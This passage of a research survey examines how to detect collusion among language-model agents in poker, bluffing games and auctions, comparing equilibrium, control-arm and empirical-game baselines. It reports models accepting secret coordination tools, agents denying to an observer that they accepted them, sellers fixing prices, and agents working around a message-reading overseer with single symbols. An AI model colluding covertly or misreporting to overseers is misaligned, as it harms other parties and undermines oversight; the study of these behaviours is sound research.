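Larger models play better but still lose to near-equilibrium opponents. In *PokerSkill*, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting lost 132 thousandths of a big blind per hand to GTO Wizard AI in two-player no-limit hold'em, with a reported error of 25. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 170, with an error of 28. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may lose less.

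Such losses understate how much an adaptive opponent could win. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. The first is taking an action that an equilibrium player would never take, which loses money even against an opponent who doesn't adapt. The second is taking reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies, which loses nothing until an opponent notices. For example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who plays rock-paper-scissors at random, but loses every round to one who has noticed the pattern. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark measures only the first kind of mistake.

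Provost and colleagues found many signs of the second. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening bet before the shared cards appeared, it raised with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 raised. At a three-player table, two opponents could notice it independently and start folding to GPT-5.3's raises but not to each other's. In a record of their moves, this would look like favouritism.

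### A biased outsider

The misreading can be large in the odd-one-out game, where the odd one out pays each of the others 1. Suppose the outsider C chooses heads 70% of the time out of habit, while A and B have no contact and each tries to earn as much as possible.

If B chooses at random, A expects to gain 0.2 per round with heads and lose 0.2 with tails. B is in the same position, so both move towards heads. Once both always choose heads, C differs from them 30% of the time and pays 2 when it does, so together they earn 0.6 per round. Neither has a reason to switch, because a player who switched to tails while the other stayed with heads would go from gaining 0.3 per round to losing 1.1. The equilibrium baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 1, so the pair has a collusion index of 0.6 without any agreement.

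If A and B can make a plan, they should both choose tails. C then differs from them 70% of the time, and they earn 1.4. This is above the ceiling because C doesn't respond to the pair's policy. The effect of coordination is the difference between the two results, 0.8.

The agreement matters because tails is risky for a player acting alone. Tails is better than heads only if the other player chooses tails more than 70% of the time, so neither has a reason to switch from heads first. Once both play tails, neither has a reason to switch back, so two players who happened to start with tails would stay there and earn 1.4 without ever communicating.

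An analyst who knows C's habit can replace both ends of the scale. The baseline becomes the 0.6 that A and B earn by responding to C separately, and the top becomes the 1.4 that they earn with their best joint reply.

| How A and B play | Pair's total | Index on the equilibrium scale | Index on the scale for this outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each at random | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Both heads | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
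| Hidden coin | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both tails | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |

The hidden coin earns the pair 1 per round against any outsider, but it forgoes the extra profit from C's habit. It therefore scores as only partial collusion on the new scale, even though no other plan would guarantee the pair more if C started to respond. The two scales measure different things, and a low score on the new one is no evidence that a pair is harmless.

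A smaller bias makes the false alarm worse. If C chooses heads with probability *h*, which is above one half, two players who respond separately end up with 2(1 − *h*) and a coordinated pair gets 2*h*. At 51% heads, these are 0.98 and 1.02. The bias leads both separate players to choose the same side, so they match every time and nearly reach the ceiling. Language models may never notice a bias of one percentage point, since at first it makes heads only 0.02 per round better than tails, but learning programs could notice it given enough rounds.

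### Profit without a partner

Experiments show how much a player can win just because its opponents are weak. Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker program, AlphaExploitem, that reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In two-player Leduc hold'em, it won about 1 big blind per hand from deliberately flawed opponents, while a program trained only against strong versions of itself won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. Hiding the record from AlphaExploitem cut its winnings roughly in half.

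These games had no third player, so all of the extra profit came from exploiting mistakes. In a three-player experiment, an analyst who used the more cautious program as the honest baseline would mistake this kind of profit for the result of collusion between the pair. This error is more likely when agents can see earlier hands, because each partner can use them to learn the outsider's habits as well as to return favours.

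Language models can exploit weak opponents too. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), eight models played Leduc hold'em against four conventional programs. CFR+ beat all eight. GPT-4.1-mini lost 24 chips to CFR+ over 100 games but won 60.5 from a program trained with a deep Q-network, a neural version of Q-learning. The exact figures are unreliable because a player can lose up to 14 chips in a single game and 100 games is a small sample. Still, a model that loses to an equilibrium strategy can beat another flawed player, and we can't infer the size of that win from its result against the equilibrium strategy.

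Differences in ability have the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, and finds that stronger agents raise the total surplus and also extract more of it from weaker ones. If an experimenter pairs two strong models against a weaker outsider, the pair should come out ahead even if its members do not coordinate. Rotating the seats doesn't remove this advantage, because the outsider is the weakest player in every seat.

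Private advice can make a pair stronger without making it collusive. PokerSkill adds a library of rules written by expert players to the prompt and selects those that fit the current hand. With it, GPT-5.5 lost 57 instead of 132. This improvement of 75 is larger than the 53 that strong colluders gained by working together in Mazrooei and colleagues' poker test, although the games differ. The same concern applies to Zeng and Rudzicz's tool for private strategic advice. An experimenter can find out how much of a pair's gain comes from better individual play by giving the same advice to one player alone, or to two players who don't know who else has it.

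### Copies of one model

Experimenters often use several copies of one model, and these can coordinate without communicating because they reason similarly. The clearest example comes from Liar's Poker. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and the players bid on how many times a digit appears across all hands. Each bid must be higher than the last. When all the other players challenge the final bid, the bidder wins 1 from each of them if the bid was right and otherwise pays each of them 1.

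In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program, Solly, to play small versions of this game at the level of former Wall Street players. In a preliminary test, Solly played against two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Per 100 rounds, one copy won 15, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3.

Dewey and colleagues suggest that the two copies engage in "a subtle form of collusion". Each copy bids according to the expected counts given its own digits, without bluffing, and treats other players' bids as honest. A bid from one copy therefore accurately reveals its digits to the other, and the copy that acts just before Solly profits most. The copies' written reasoning showed no adaptation to the other players and no planning for later rounds. Dewey and colleagues compare the copies to two people who commit to a strategy in advance and never deviate from it.

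The scores provide little evidence of harm to Solly. Together the copies won 3 per 100 rounds. When Solly played 100 rounds against two people, its average had a standard error of 15, so even 1,000 rounds would leave an error of almost 5. Most of the money moved from one copy to the other. The copy that lost it did so heavily, so the result doesn't meet Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, which requires every colluder to gain. Solly also had weaknesses that a player could exploit without a partner. A program that Dewey and colleagues trained to exploit them won about 25 per 100 rounds from two copies of Solly.

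Copies of the same model could do far more damage in the odd-one-out game. If A and B are copies, receive the same prompt and always give their most likely reply, they make the same choice in every round. If that choice also varies with the record of earlier rounds in a way that C can't predict, it replaces the secret list of heads and tails, and the pair can reach the ceiling of 1 with no messages and no common plan. If C is a third copy with the same prompt, all three make the same choice and nobody pays.

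It is debatable whether two such copies are colluding. C loses as much as if they had agreed on a list, so a definition based on payoffs counts them as colluding. Rose and colleagues' definition excludes them if they haven't communicated in any way, including by watching each other's moves. It is therefore useful to report matching between copies separately from whatever a communication channel adds.

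To separate the effect of similarity from that of communication, an experimenter can pair either two copies of one model or two different models against the same outsider, and run each pair with and without a private channel. Comparing the two versions without a channel shows how much the pair gains from similarity. Comparing the same kind of pair with and without the channel shows the effect of communication. The different models should be similarly strong when they play alone, or the comparison will also measure ability. Varying the sampling settings is also a useful check, because the rigid behaviour that Kingston and colleagues observed became much rarer with a little randomness.

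### The same agents without a channel

The most direct replacement for an equilibrium baseline is a control arm, in which the same agents play without the suspected means of colluding. In the example with C's habit, A and B earn 0.6 without a channel and 1.4 with one. The analyst can measure this difference of 0.8 without computing an equilibrium. With the error rates used earlier, detecting a difference this large takes only about 21 independent rounds in each arm, or 21 sessions if the agents remember earlier rounds.

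The two arms should differ only in the channel, which is hard to arrange. When Kingston and colleagues gave their models a summary of earlier hands, rigidity fell in 9 of the 13 cases where it could. They note that any longer prompt might have had the same effect, and that they didn't run a control with irrelevant text of equal length. The control agents need the neutral messages described earlier because a private channel also lengthens the prompt.

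The outsider's play may also change between arms. Suppose that when A and B start to choose tails, C gradually responds by lowering its share of heads from 70% to 55%. The pair then earns 1.1, only 0.5 more than in the control arm. Against the original C, the pair's new policy would have earned 0.8 more, so C's response reduced the gain by 0.3. To separate the effect of the pair's policy from that of C's response, the experimenter can program the outsider to follow its policy from the control arm. A second set of sessions with an outsider that can respond then shows whether the gain lasts.

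### A stranger in the partner's seat

Replacing one of the suspects shows whether the gain depends on that partner. The replacement should come from the control arm, so that it plays the same game equally well but has never had contact with A. When C chooses heads 70% of the time, the replacement always chooses heads. The table gives the combined total for A and its partner.

| What A and B were doing | A with B | A with the stranger |
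|---|---|---|
| Responding separately to C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Following an agreement on tails | 1.4 | −1 |
| Following a hidden list | 1 | −0.2 |

Replacing B with a stranger costs the honest pair nothing, but both colluding pairs do badly. A stranger from another colluding pair would be a poor choice because it might also have settled on tails, which would leave the total at 1.4.

Pricing programs can earn more with a partner they trained with than with an unfamiliar one. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained Q-learning programs in pairs to set prices, then matched them with programs from other pairs. Programs that had trained together could exceed 80% on Calvano and colleagues' profit index with little or no further learning. Programs from different pairs reached about 50% to 70% when they kept learning for 10,000 rounds and used the strategies that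 did best in the experiment. Without further learning, they could earn less than the competitive profit.

Luo and colleagues excluded identical programs and programs that had trained together from their main comparison. The drop in profit when partners were replaced by strangers suggests that much of the profit came from habits specific to the pair. Such habits can develop without intent to collude, so the drop narrows down the cause but doesn't prove an agreement. The experimenter can then examine what the partners had in common, such as messages, training or an earlier session.

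### A channel that everyone can read

A private channel lets a pair communicate and keeps others from listening, while a public channel only lets them communicate. If A announces "tails next" and C can read it, C should also choose tails and lose nothing. So if the pair's gain disappears when the channel is public, it depended on secrecy.

A gain that remains when the channel is public is more ambiguous. C may have read the announcement but failed to use it, as might happen with a model whose moves don't follow its beliefs. A and B would then still earn 1.4. To check this, the experimenter can state the pair's plan in C's prompt and see whether C's move changes. If it doesn't, the public-channel result is little evidence about whether the gain depends on secrecy, because C could not have defended itself anyway.

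Letting C write messages changes the game further, because C could offer B a better deal than A does or distract them both. It therefore helps to compare a channel that C can only read with one where it can also write. The control results from *Liar's Bar* in the next section should be interpreted with the same care, since those experiments also use language models as outsiders.

### Quantal response equilibrium

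Control arms require new runs for every model. Quantal response equilibrium instead changes the theory to allow for mistakes. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995. Players still tend to choose better actions more often, but they sometimes choose worse ones, and a mistake becomes less likely as its cost rises. In the most common version, the probability of an action *a* is

*P*(*a*) = exp(*λU*(*a*)) ÷ Σ exp(*λU*(*a′*)),

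where *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of the action, the sum runs over all legal actions, and *λ* measures how precisely the player responds to payoffs. At *λ* = 0 the player chooses at random, and as *λ* grows the player comes closer to a best response. The expected payoffs take the other players' mistakes into account, so all the policies have to fit together, as in a Nash equilibrium.

In the odd-one-out game, keep C at 70% heads and let A and B follow the formula without any contact. If each chooses heads with probability *q*, heads is worth 2*q* − 0.6 more than tails, and *q* must satisfy

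ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = *λ*(2*q* − 0.6).

| Precision *λ* | Each chooses heads | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 68% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.55 |
| Very large | 100% | 0.60 |

The baseline for players who don't collude thus depends on how precise they are. Earnings of 0.4 are probably not suspicious if *λ* is 2, but they are if *λ* is 1. The experimenter should estimate *λ* from the control arm, because an estimate from the suspected pair's own play could count some of their coordination as precision.

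The formula can also account for C's habit. If all three players have a *λ* of about 1.06, one equilibrium has each of them choosing heads 70% of the time, because each is loosely following the other two. Everyone then earns zero on average. Random play is also an equilibrium at the same *λ*, so quantal response does not remove the problem of several equilibria. In the example with C fixed, a second solution appears when *λ* is above about 5.5, where A and B both mostly choose tails.

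For language models, the formula's weak point is its assumption that players rarely make mistakes that greatly reduce their payoff. Models sometimes misread their cards, as GPT-5.3 did, and then can't tell how much the mistake will reduce their payoff. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a small model reasoned correctly that it should fold and then raised. The formula doesn't fit a model that makes the same move whatever cards it holds, unless the payoffs happen to favour that move in every situation.

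A more flexible formula could allow for these mistakes, but Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of play in a game with simultaneous moves if the distribution of errors is unrestricted. It could then fit a colluding pair as well as an honest one. Data can contradict the version with a single *λ*, so an experimenter should check that it predicts play in the control arm before using it as a baseline.

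### Games estimated from play

Another approach makes no assumption about how the agents make mistakes. The experimenter lets agents play each other, records what they earn, and analyses the results as a new game in which each player's only decision is which agent to send. Researchers call this empirical game-theoretic analysis. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of agents, each defined by its model, prompt and any earlier history.
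2. Have every combination of agents play many times, and average the payoffs.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the resulting table. This may be a mixture, with a probability for each agent.
4. For each agent, calculate its regret: how much less it earns than the equilibrium payoff when everyone else draws agents from the equilibrium mixture.

For example, suppose each player in the odd-one-out game can send either an agent that always chooses heads or one of C's type, which chooses heads 70% of the time. The always-heads agent earns more whichever agents the other two players send, so in equilibrium everyone sends it and earns zero. C's type loses 0.6 per round against two always-heads agents, so its regret is 0.6. A and B together earned the same amount by responding separately, so C's loss to them follows from sending a worse agent and can be explained without any agreement between them. A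 pair that earns 1.4 has taken 0.8 more than C's regret.

Luo and colleagues used this method to test whether collusive agents can survive among others chosen for profit. They ran language models in a market with two firms, four possible prices and 50 rounds. For GPT-5-mini, they compared six agents that differed in their prompts and starting histories. The prompt gave no strategic advice, advised the agent to stay profitable against an opponent that responds well, or advised it to predict the other firm's actions and respond to them. The agent started with no history or with a record of earlier play against a copy of itself, a collusive Q-learning program, or a player that copied its opponent's last move.

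Two of the six agents had no regret, and either could form an equilibrium alone. One had played the Q-learning program and received no advice, while the other had played the copying opponent and was advised to predict its rival. Profits were near monopoly levels whether each agent played its own type or the other. The agent without advice or history mostly charged the competitive price unless the market started at collusive prices.

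The same model can therefore look competitive or collusive depending on the history in its prompt. Agents in the control arm need the same history as the agents suspected of collusion, except for any contact the suspected agents had with each other. The high profits also formed an equilibrium among the available agents, so they would count as normal under this baseline. An empirical game measures whether an agent is a good choice given what others use, which can hide harm to customers because they are not players.

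The result also depends on which agents are included. If the odd-one-out example also includes an agent that always chooses tails, an equal mixture of heads and tails becomes an equilibrium. C's type has no regret against that mixture, so the 0.6 seems to need another explanation. When a game has several equilibria, Luo and colleagues report regret against the one that spreads its probability most widely. An experimenter should state such a rule in advance and check how much the result changes under a different rule.

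Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues show in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* why the set should include simple agents. They estimated a game among nine language-model variants, a trained program and several fixed rules, which negotiated how to divide items they valued differently. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models that a comparison among language models alone could have missed. Smithline and colleagues also resampled their data to estimate uncertainty, because a small error in the payoff table can change the game's equilibrium.

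With three players, the number of combinations grows quickly. Six agents form 21 different pairs but 56 groups of three, not counting different seat orders. The experimenter also has to keep suspected partners out of the runs that define the baseline, as Luo and colleagues did, because otherwise the baseline already includes the coordination that the experiment is meant to measure.

### What an equilibrium still offers

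None of these alternatives is as easy to reproduce as an equilibrium. Kingston and colleagues used CFR+ because in small games it is precise, takes little compute and can be checked. They acknowledge that measuring distance from its solution ignores other equilibria, penalises equally good moves, and gives no credit for exploiting a weak opponent. But anyone with the rules can compute the same reference, and it doesn't change when a company updates its model. A baseline measured with one model may be impossible to check a year later. Luo and colleagues, for example, couldn't repeat an experiment by Fish and colleagues because the original models were no longer available. The newer models they tried mostly priced competitively under a similar prompt, although Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

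An equilibrium also doesn't depend on the agents under test, which matters when they collude even in the control arm. Suppose A and B are copies that match in every round without a channel and together earn 1 per round from an outsider, C, who chooses at random. Adding a channel can't raise their total, so the difference between the two arms is zero, even though C loses 1 per round in both. Only a comparison with a reference from outside the experiment, such as the equilibrium payoff of 0, reveals this loss. The same problem arises in markets when language models set high prices without exchanging messages.

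An experimenter should therefore report the pair's payoff relative to both the equilibrium and the control arm. In the example with C's habit, the pair's total of 1.4 is 1.4 above the equilibrium and 0.8 above the control arm. C loses 1.4 compared with fair play, 0.8 of it because A and B coordinate. C loses the other 0.6 because it is predictable, and could avoid that loss by choosing at random.

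Equilibrium analysis also gives an upper limit on how much a competent outsider can lose. If C chooses heads half the time, it loses at most 1 per round on average, whatever A and B share and however they play. Experiments cannot guarantee this limit, because the next pair of agents might find a plan that earlier pairs missed. The limit holds only if C plays this way. If C chooses heads 70% of the time, it can lose an average of 1.4 per round.

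## Experiments with language-model agents

Zeng and Rudzicz's study of secret tools comes close to the experiments described so far. Several language models play a game with private information, and two of them can obtain a secret tool for working together. The same agents also play without the tool. Zeng and Rudzicz did not compute an equilibrium or a coalition ceiling, so the runs without the tool are their only baseline. Studies of auctions have relied on a conventional market price or used another model to interpret the messages.

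### Liar's Bar

*Liar's Bar* is a bluffing game for up to four players. The deck has eight Kings, eight Queens, eight Aces and four Jokers. In each round, one rank is the target, and Jokers count as that rank. Zeng and Rudzicz gave every player two target cards, two other cards and one Joker, so that no player had a better hand.

Players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming they are all target cards. Only the next player may challenge the claim. A challenge reveals the cards and ends the round. The loser, either the caught bluffer or the mistaken challenger, fires a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. The first shot eliminates the player with probability 1/6, and the risk rises with every shot until the sixth, which is certain to eliminate them. The game goes on until one player is left.

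| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Challenging a bluff | +2 |
| Letting an honest play pass | +2 |
| Challenging an honest play and surviving the shot | −1 |
| Emptying one's hand without a challenge | +2 |
| Surviving a round in which another player drops out | +1 |
| Dropping out | −2 |
| Being the last survivor | +3 |
| Being the second-last survivor | +2 |

The points don't sum to zero. If one player makes an honest play and the next lets it pass, the second player gains two points and nobody loses any. A pair can therefore raise its score without lowering anyone else's, which isn't possible in poker.

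### Offers of a secret tool

A pair forms in three steps:

1. One agent receives an optional offer of a tool. It accepts or refuses, and names a partner if it accepts.
2. The partner receives an invitation and makes its own decision.
3. If both accept, the tool becomes active for the two of them, and the other players learn nothing about it.

The tool is either a private message channel or private strategic hints. In the baseline wording, Zeng and Rudzicz present it as coming from the game's designer and call it unfair to the other players.

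Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time under this wording. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then dropped the references to unfairness and to fighting other players, and offered a "private communication channel" that the others would not know about. Claude accepted this channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. When the hints were also worded neutrally, Claude accepted them 49% of the time and Qwen 90%.

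These two models did not accept every neutrally worded offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered similar tools that were open to all players, Qwen refused them and Claude accepted at most 37% of the time. Removing only the word "unfair" had no effect on Claude but raised Qwen's acceptance of hints to 86%. Adding a list of ethical concerns lowered acceptance for most models. It fell to 16% or less among all the larger and commercial models, although three of the four smallest still accepted more than half of the offers.

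Recognising that a tool is unfair does not predict refusal. Zeng and Rudzicz collected 40 explanations from GPT-4.1, which accepted the tool, and 40 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused it. The explanations mentioned unfairness in 90% of the acceptances and 87.5% of the refusals. The stated goal mattered more for GPT-4.1. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, its acceptance of hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted every channel.

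Acceptance rates also overstate how often a pair forms at a mixed table. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint offer, it invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation. Only 3% of the hint offers made to GPT-4.1 led to an active tool.

Four newer models show the same dependence on wording. The table gives the share of offers each accepted.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
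|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 50 offers, ten with each of five versions of the prompt. These give less information than 50 independent offers would, because a model's decision can depend almost entirely on the version. When the prompt mentioned an evaluator who could inspect the decision, Claude Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel 20% of the time. The standard deviation across versions was 44.7 percentage points, so the model must have always accepted under one version and always refused under the other four.

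An experimenter can't rely on the agents to report their own decisions either. Zeng and Rudzicz later asked agents that had accepted a tool described in neutral terms whether they had accepted it. In 72 of 456 cases the agent denied it, and in 65 of those it also chose to keep the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the prompt described an observer who could see only the agent's public report. Claude Sonnet 5 denied every acceptance under that condition, but it also denied most of its acceptances of fair tools, so its denials are not a reliable sign of collusion. The system's logs are a better way to establish whether a pair has a tool.

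### Play with and without the tool

The newer models only answered offers, while four older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters played the games. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B became partners, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were the outsiders. Each run lasted 50 games, and the tool became active at game 20. Zeng and Rudzicz ran each condition with three random seeds. They also split the runs without a tool at game 20, to check whether play would have changed anyway.

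The table compares games 1–19 with games 20–50. Scores are average points per player per game. For the runs without a tool, "partners" means the same two models.

| Measure | No tool | Secret channel | Secret hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' challenge rate | 0.961 → 0.962 | 0.976 → 0.307 | 0.850 → 0.495 |
| Partners' bluff rate | 0.466 → 0.465 | 0.439 → 0.514 | 0.432 → 0.480 |
| Partners' score | 8.36 → 8.65 | 10.33 → 31.80 | 11.88 → 21.89 |
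| Outsiders' challenge rate | 0.572 → 0.564 | 0.653 → 0.534 | 0.650 → 0.548 |
| Outsiders' score | 3.90 → 3.89 | 2.99 → 3.06 | 2.36 → 3.08 |

With the channel, the partners' challenge rate fell by about two thirds and their scores tripled. Neither changed much in the runs without a tool. Before anyone had a tool, the partners' scores already differed by up to 3.5 points between conditions, so a small gain would have been hard to interpret, but with the channel they gained more than 21 points.

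The evidence of harm to the outsiders is much weaker. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of weak collusion requires every victim's payoff to fall. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that this condition was met, because the outsiders averaged 3.06 with the channel and 3.89 in the corresponding games without a tool. But the outsiders in the channel runs were already 0.91 behind those in the no-tool games before the channel opened, and were 0.83 behind afterwards. On these figures, the outsiders' scores didn't fall, and with the hints they rose slightly, although the partners gained a great deal.

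The outsiders did fall further behind, which matters because the player with the most points wins. Zeng and Rudzicz measure this with an equality score, which is 1 when all players earn the same amount and would be 0.5 if two players split all the points equally. The score was 0.741 without a tool, 0.694 with the hints and 0.595 with the channel. Even without a tool, the partners scored more than twice as much as the outsiders, so part of the inequality reflects differences between the models.

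### Where the partners' gain came from

Before they had a tool, the partners challenged almost every play they could. Under the scoring rules, this was probably a mistake. Suppose a player considers only the immediate points and no revolver has been fired yet. Challenging a bluff earns 2 points, plus another if the bluffer drops out (a one-in-six chance), or 2.17 on average. Challenging an honest play loses 1.17 points on average. Letting a play pass earns 2 points if it was honest and nothing if it was a bluff. Challenging is therefore better only if the previous player is more than 59% likely to be bluffing.

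| Previous player's bluff rate | Always challenge | Never challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the partners before the channel) | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 60% (the outsiders) | 0.83 | 0.80 |

A player who stopped challenging would therefore have gained about 0.8 points each time the other partner played, and lost almost nothing against the outsiders. It could have done this without coordinating with its partner, so some of the partners' gain may come from no longer challenging too often rather than from collusion. Advising one agent to challenge less often, without giving it a partner, would show how much.

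At a full table, each player can challenge only the player before it, so at most one partner can challenge the other. If that partner stopped and the other kept challenging an outsider as before, the average of their two challenge rates would fall to about one half, but it fell to 0.307. The partners probably also challenged outsiders less often, or made many of their decisions after the outsiders had dropped out.

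The second possibility could explain the very high scores. If only the two partners remain and neither challenges, each earns two points whenever the other plays honestly, and the round continues instead of ending with a shot. The outsiders are already out of the game and lose nothing more. The reported challenge rate combines partners' challenges to each other with their challenges to outsiders, so it doesn't separate these explanations. Comparing the two rates with the same number of players left would separate them.

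The partners often coordinated openly in their messages. Zeng and Rudzicz searched 1,869 of these messages, from 31 games, for typical phrases and found that 79.6% revealed the sender's cards, 73.7% promised not to challenge the partner, and 73.6% named an opponent to target. These counts are based only on wording, and some of the messages were false. One partner claimed to hold three Aces, a Queen and a Joker, which is impossible because every hand has exactly two target cards and one Joker. In another message, Luke, the Llama-3 player, agreed to take down "Lily and Luke", naming himself as a target. Only the partners' moves could show whether they acted on what they told each other about their cards.

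It is also unclear how far the partners devised the agreement themselves. Zeng and Rudzicz write that no prompt requested the promises not to challenge. However, the invitation to share hints lists a commitment never to challenge the partner who sent it, and they state that the channel's invitation differs only in the tool's name and benefits. They also acknowledge that the hints repeat the instruction in every round. Agents that accepted a tool may therefore have been following its instructions when they stopped challenging. Testing a channel with a neutral invitation would show whether agents reach the same agreement unprompted.

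Zeng and Rudzicz tested the same tools in *Cleanup*, where agents collect apples on a grid that everyone can see and can freeze a neighbour for five steps. There the pattern was reversed, and the channel hurt the outsiders without raising the partners' average score. The outsiders' average fell from 5.54 to 0.32, while the partners' went from 6.79 to 5.87, about the same as in the runs without a tool.

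All of these results rest on three runs per condition. The agents keep impressions of one another from earlier games, so the games within a run are not independent, and Zeng and Rudzicz describe their significance tests as exploratory. Without a coalition ceiling, it is unclear how close the partners came to their best possible result. Larger models may also play differently from these four.

### Sellers with a message channel

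Auctions also involve private information when traders know only their own valuations. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which language models act as five sellers and five buyers. Each unit costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every seller can ask a price and every buyer can bid. The market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair trades at the average of its two prices. Using GPT-4.1, Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions in which each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, and ten sessions without these messages.

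The choice of $90 as the competitive price is a convention that divides the $20 surplus equally. At any price between $80 and $100, all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy, so the whole range is consistent with competition. A price of $95 could mean that the sellers colluded or that they bargained better than the buyers. Prices in the sessions without messages are a more useful baseline than $90.

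The table gives the average trade price and the sellers' combined profit per session. The last column is a rough estimate of how many units they sold, found by dividing the profit by the average profit per unit. The maximum is 150.

| Condition | Price | Sellers' profit | Approximate units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
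| Messages, with pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With messages, the price rose by $2.81 and the sellers' profit fell by about a quarter. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the price difference is a little under two standard errors and the profit difference only slightly more than one, so neither is well established with ten sessions per arm. The direction is still informative, because the sellers held out for higher prices but sold less, so the buyers lost and the sellers didn't gain. Under a definition based on payoffs, this is at most an unsuccessful attempt to collude. Agrawal and colleagues note that sellers often made less profit when they colluded more.

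The study's conclusion that messages increase collusion rests on other measures. The sellers' asking prices stayed above $90 and grew more alike during the session. GPT-4.1-mini rated the sellers' written plans for signs of coordination on a scale from 1 to 4, without seeing their messages. The ratings were higher when the sellers could communicate. This is good evidence that the sellers tried to coordinate, but, as in COLOSSEUM, rating what agents write does not measure the harm they do.

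The largest price increase came from a message in which the sellers' chief executive warned that an agent without healthy profit margins would be "decommissioned". The same message announced a score based on the average price of each seller's trades. A seller trying to raise this score has a reason to ask for higher prices even without communicating with other sellers, a possibility Agrawal and colleagues mention. They tested the pressure only in sessions where sellers could message each other, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase depended on communication. Testing a fourth combination, pressure without messages between sellers, would show this.

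In the sessions with an overseer, another model read the sellers' messages. If it gave them the highest rating for collusion, the sellers could only send messages of at most five characters for the rest of the session. Some then sent single symbols such as a downward arrow. Prices were lower than in any other condition, but the treatment combined a warning, monitoring and a strict limit on message length, any of which might have caused the difference.

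The choice of model had a smaller effect. When Agrawal and colleagues varied the sellers, GPT-4.1 sold at an average of $91.44 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $88.63. A mixed group sold at $89.37 and made the highest profit, $638, although the confidence intervals overlap. This also suggests that a high price is not a reliable sign of success.

### Price-fixing messages

A forum report, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a smaller market with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents have private valuations and can message anyone or stay silent. Their prompt tells them to maximise cumulative profit and doesn't mention coordination. It also defines their role as pure execution, with risk checks handled elsewhere, which could make them less cautious about the law.

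OpenAI's o3 then read the game logs and rated each agent's conduct for illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games with a rating of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4. The quoted messages strongly suggest that many agents were trying to collude. Sellers proposed minimum prices, asked each other not to undercut, and took turns making the most profitable sale.

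These percentages describe proposals and agreements, and the report doesn't compare the resulting prices with a competitive benchmark or with prices in games without messages. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote, "We've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83." To check whether the cartel caused this rise, an analyst would need to know the agents' valuations and how prices moved when sellers couldn't communicate. Because valuations are private, a price of 83 may be high in one game and ordinary in another.

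The report includes games in which sellers could not message each other, and some made arrangements with a buyer instead. In one, the seller asked 40 and the buyer bid 64, so they traded at the midpoint, 52. If both had named 52, the price would have been the same, but another seller could have asked for less or another buyer could have bid more. Choosing extreme prices with the right midpoint lets the pair get ahead of its rivals without changing the price at which it trades.

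This resembles the two-player coalitions in card games more than a cartel of all the sellers does. The pair gains by shutting out other traders, and their secret agreement on both numbers makes the extreme prices safe. A seller who asked 40 without an agreement might have to sell for much less than 52. The trick also depends on the midpoint rule, which the report acknowledges is unrealistic, so how often it occurred is weak evidence of how common it would be in markets with other rules.

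### Several models at one table

Analysts could look for collusion in the records of benchmarks that put several language models in the same game. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested seven language models and three simple programs over 242 four-player games. Players bid for animal cards and try to complete sets of four. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets.

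Players can also demand a trade from anyone who holds the same kind of animal. The challenger offers money cards face down, which can include cards worth nothing. The other player either accepts without looking and hands over the animals, or makes a hidden counteroffer. If there is a counteroffer, the two players exchange their money and the higher offer wins the animals.

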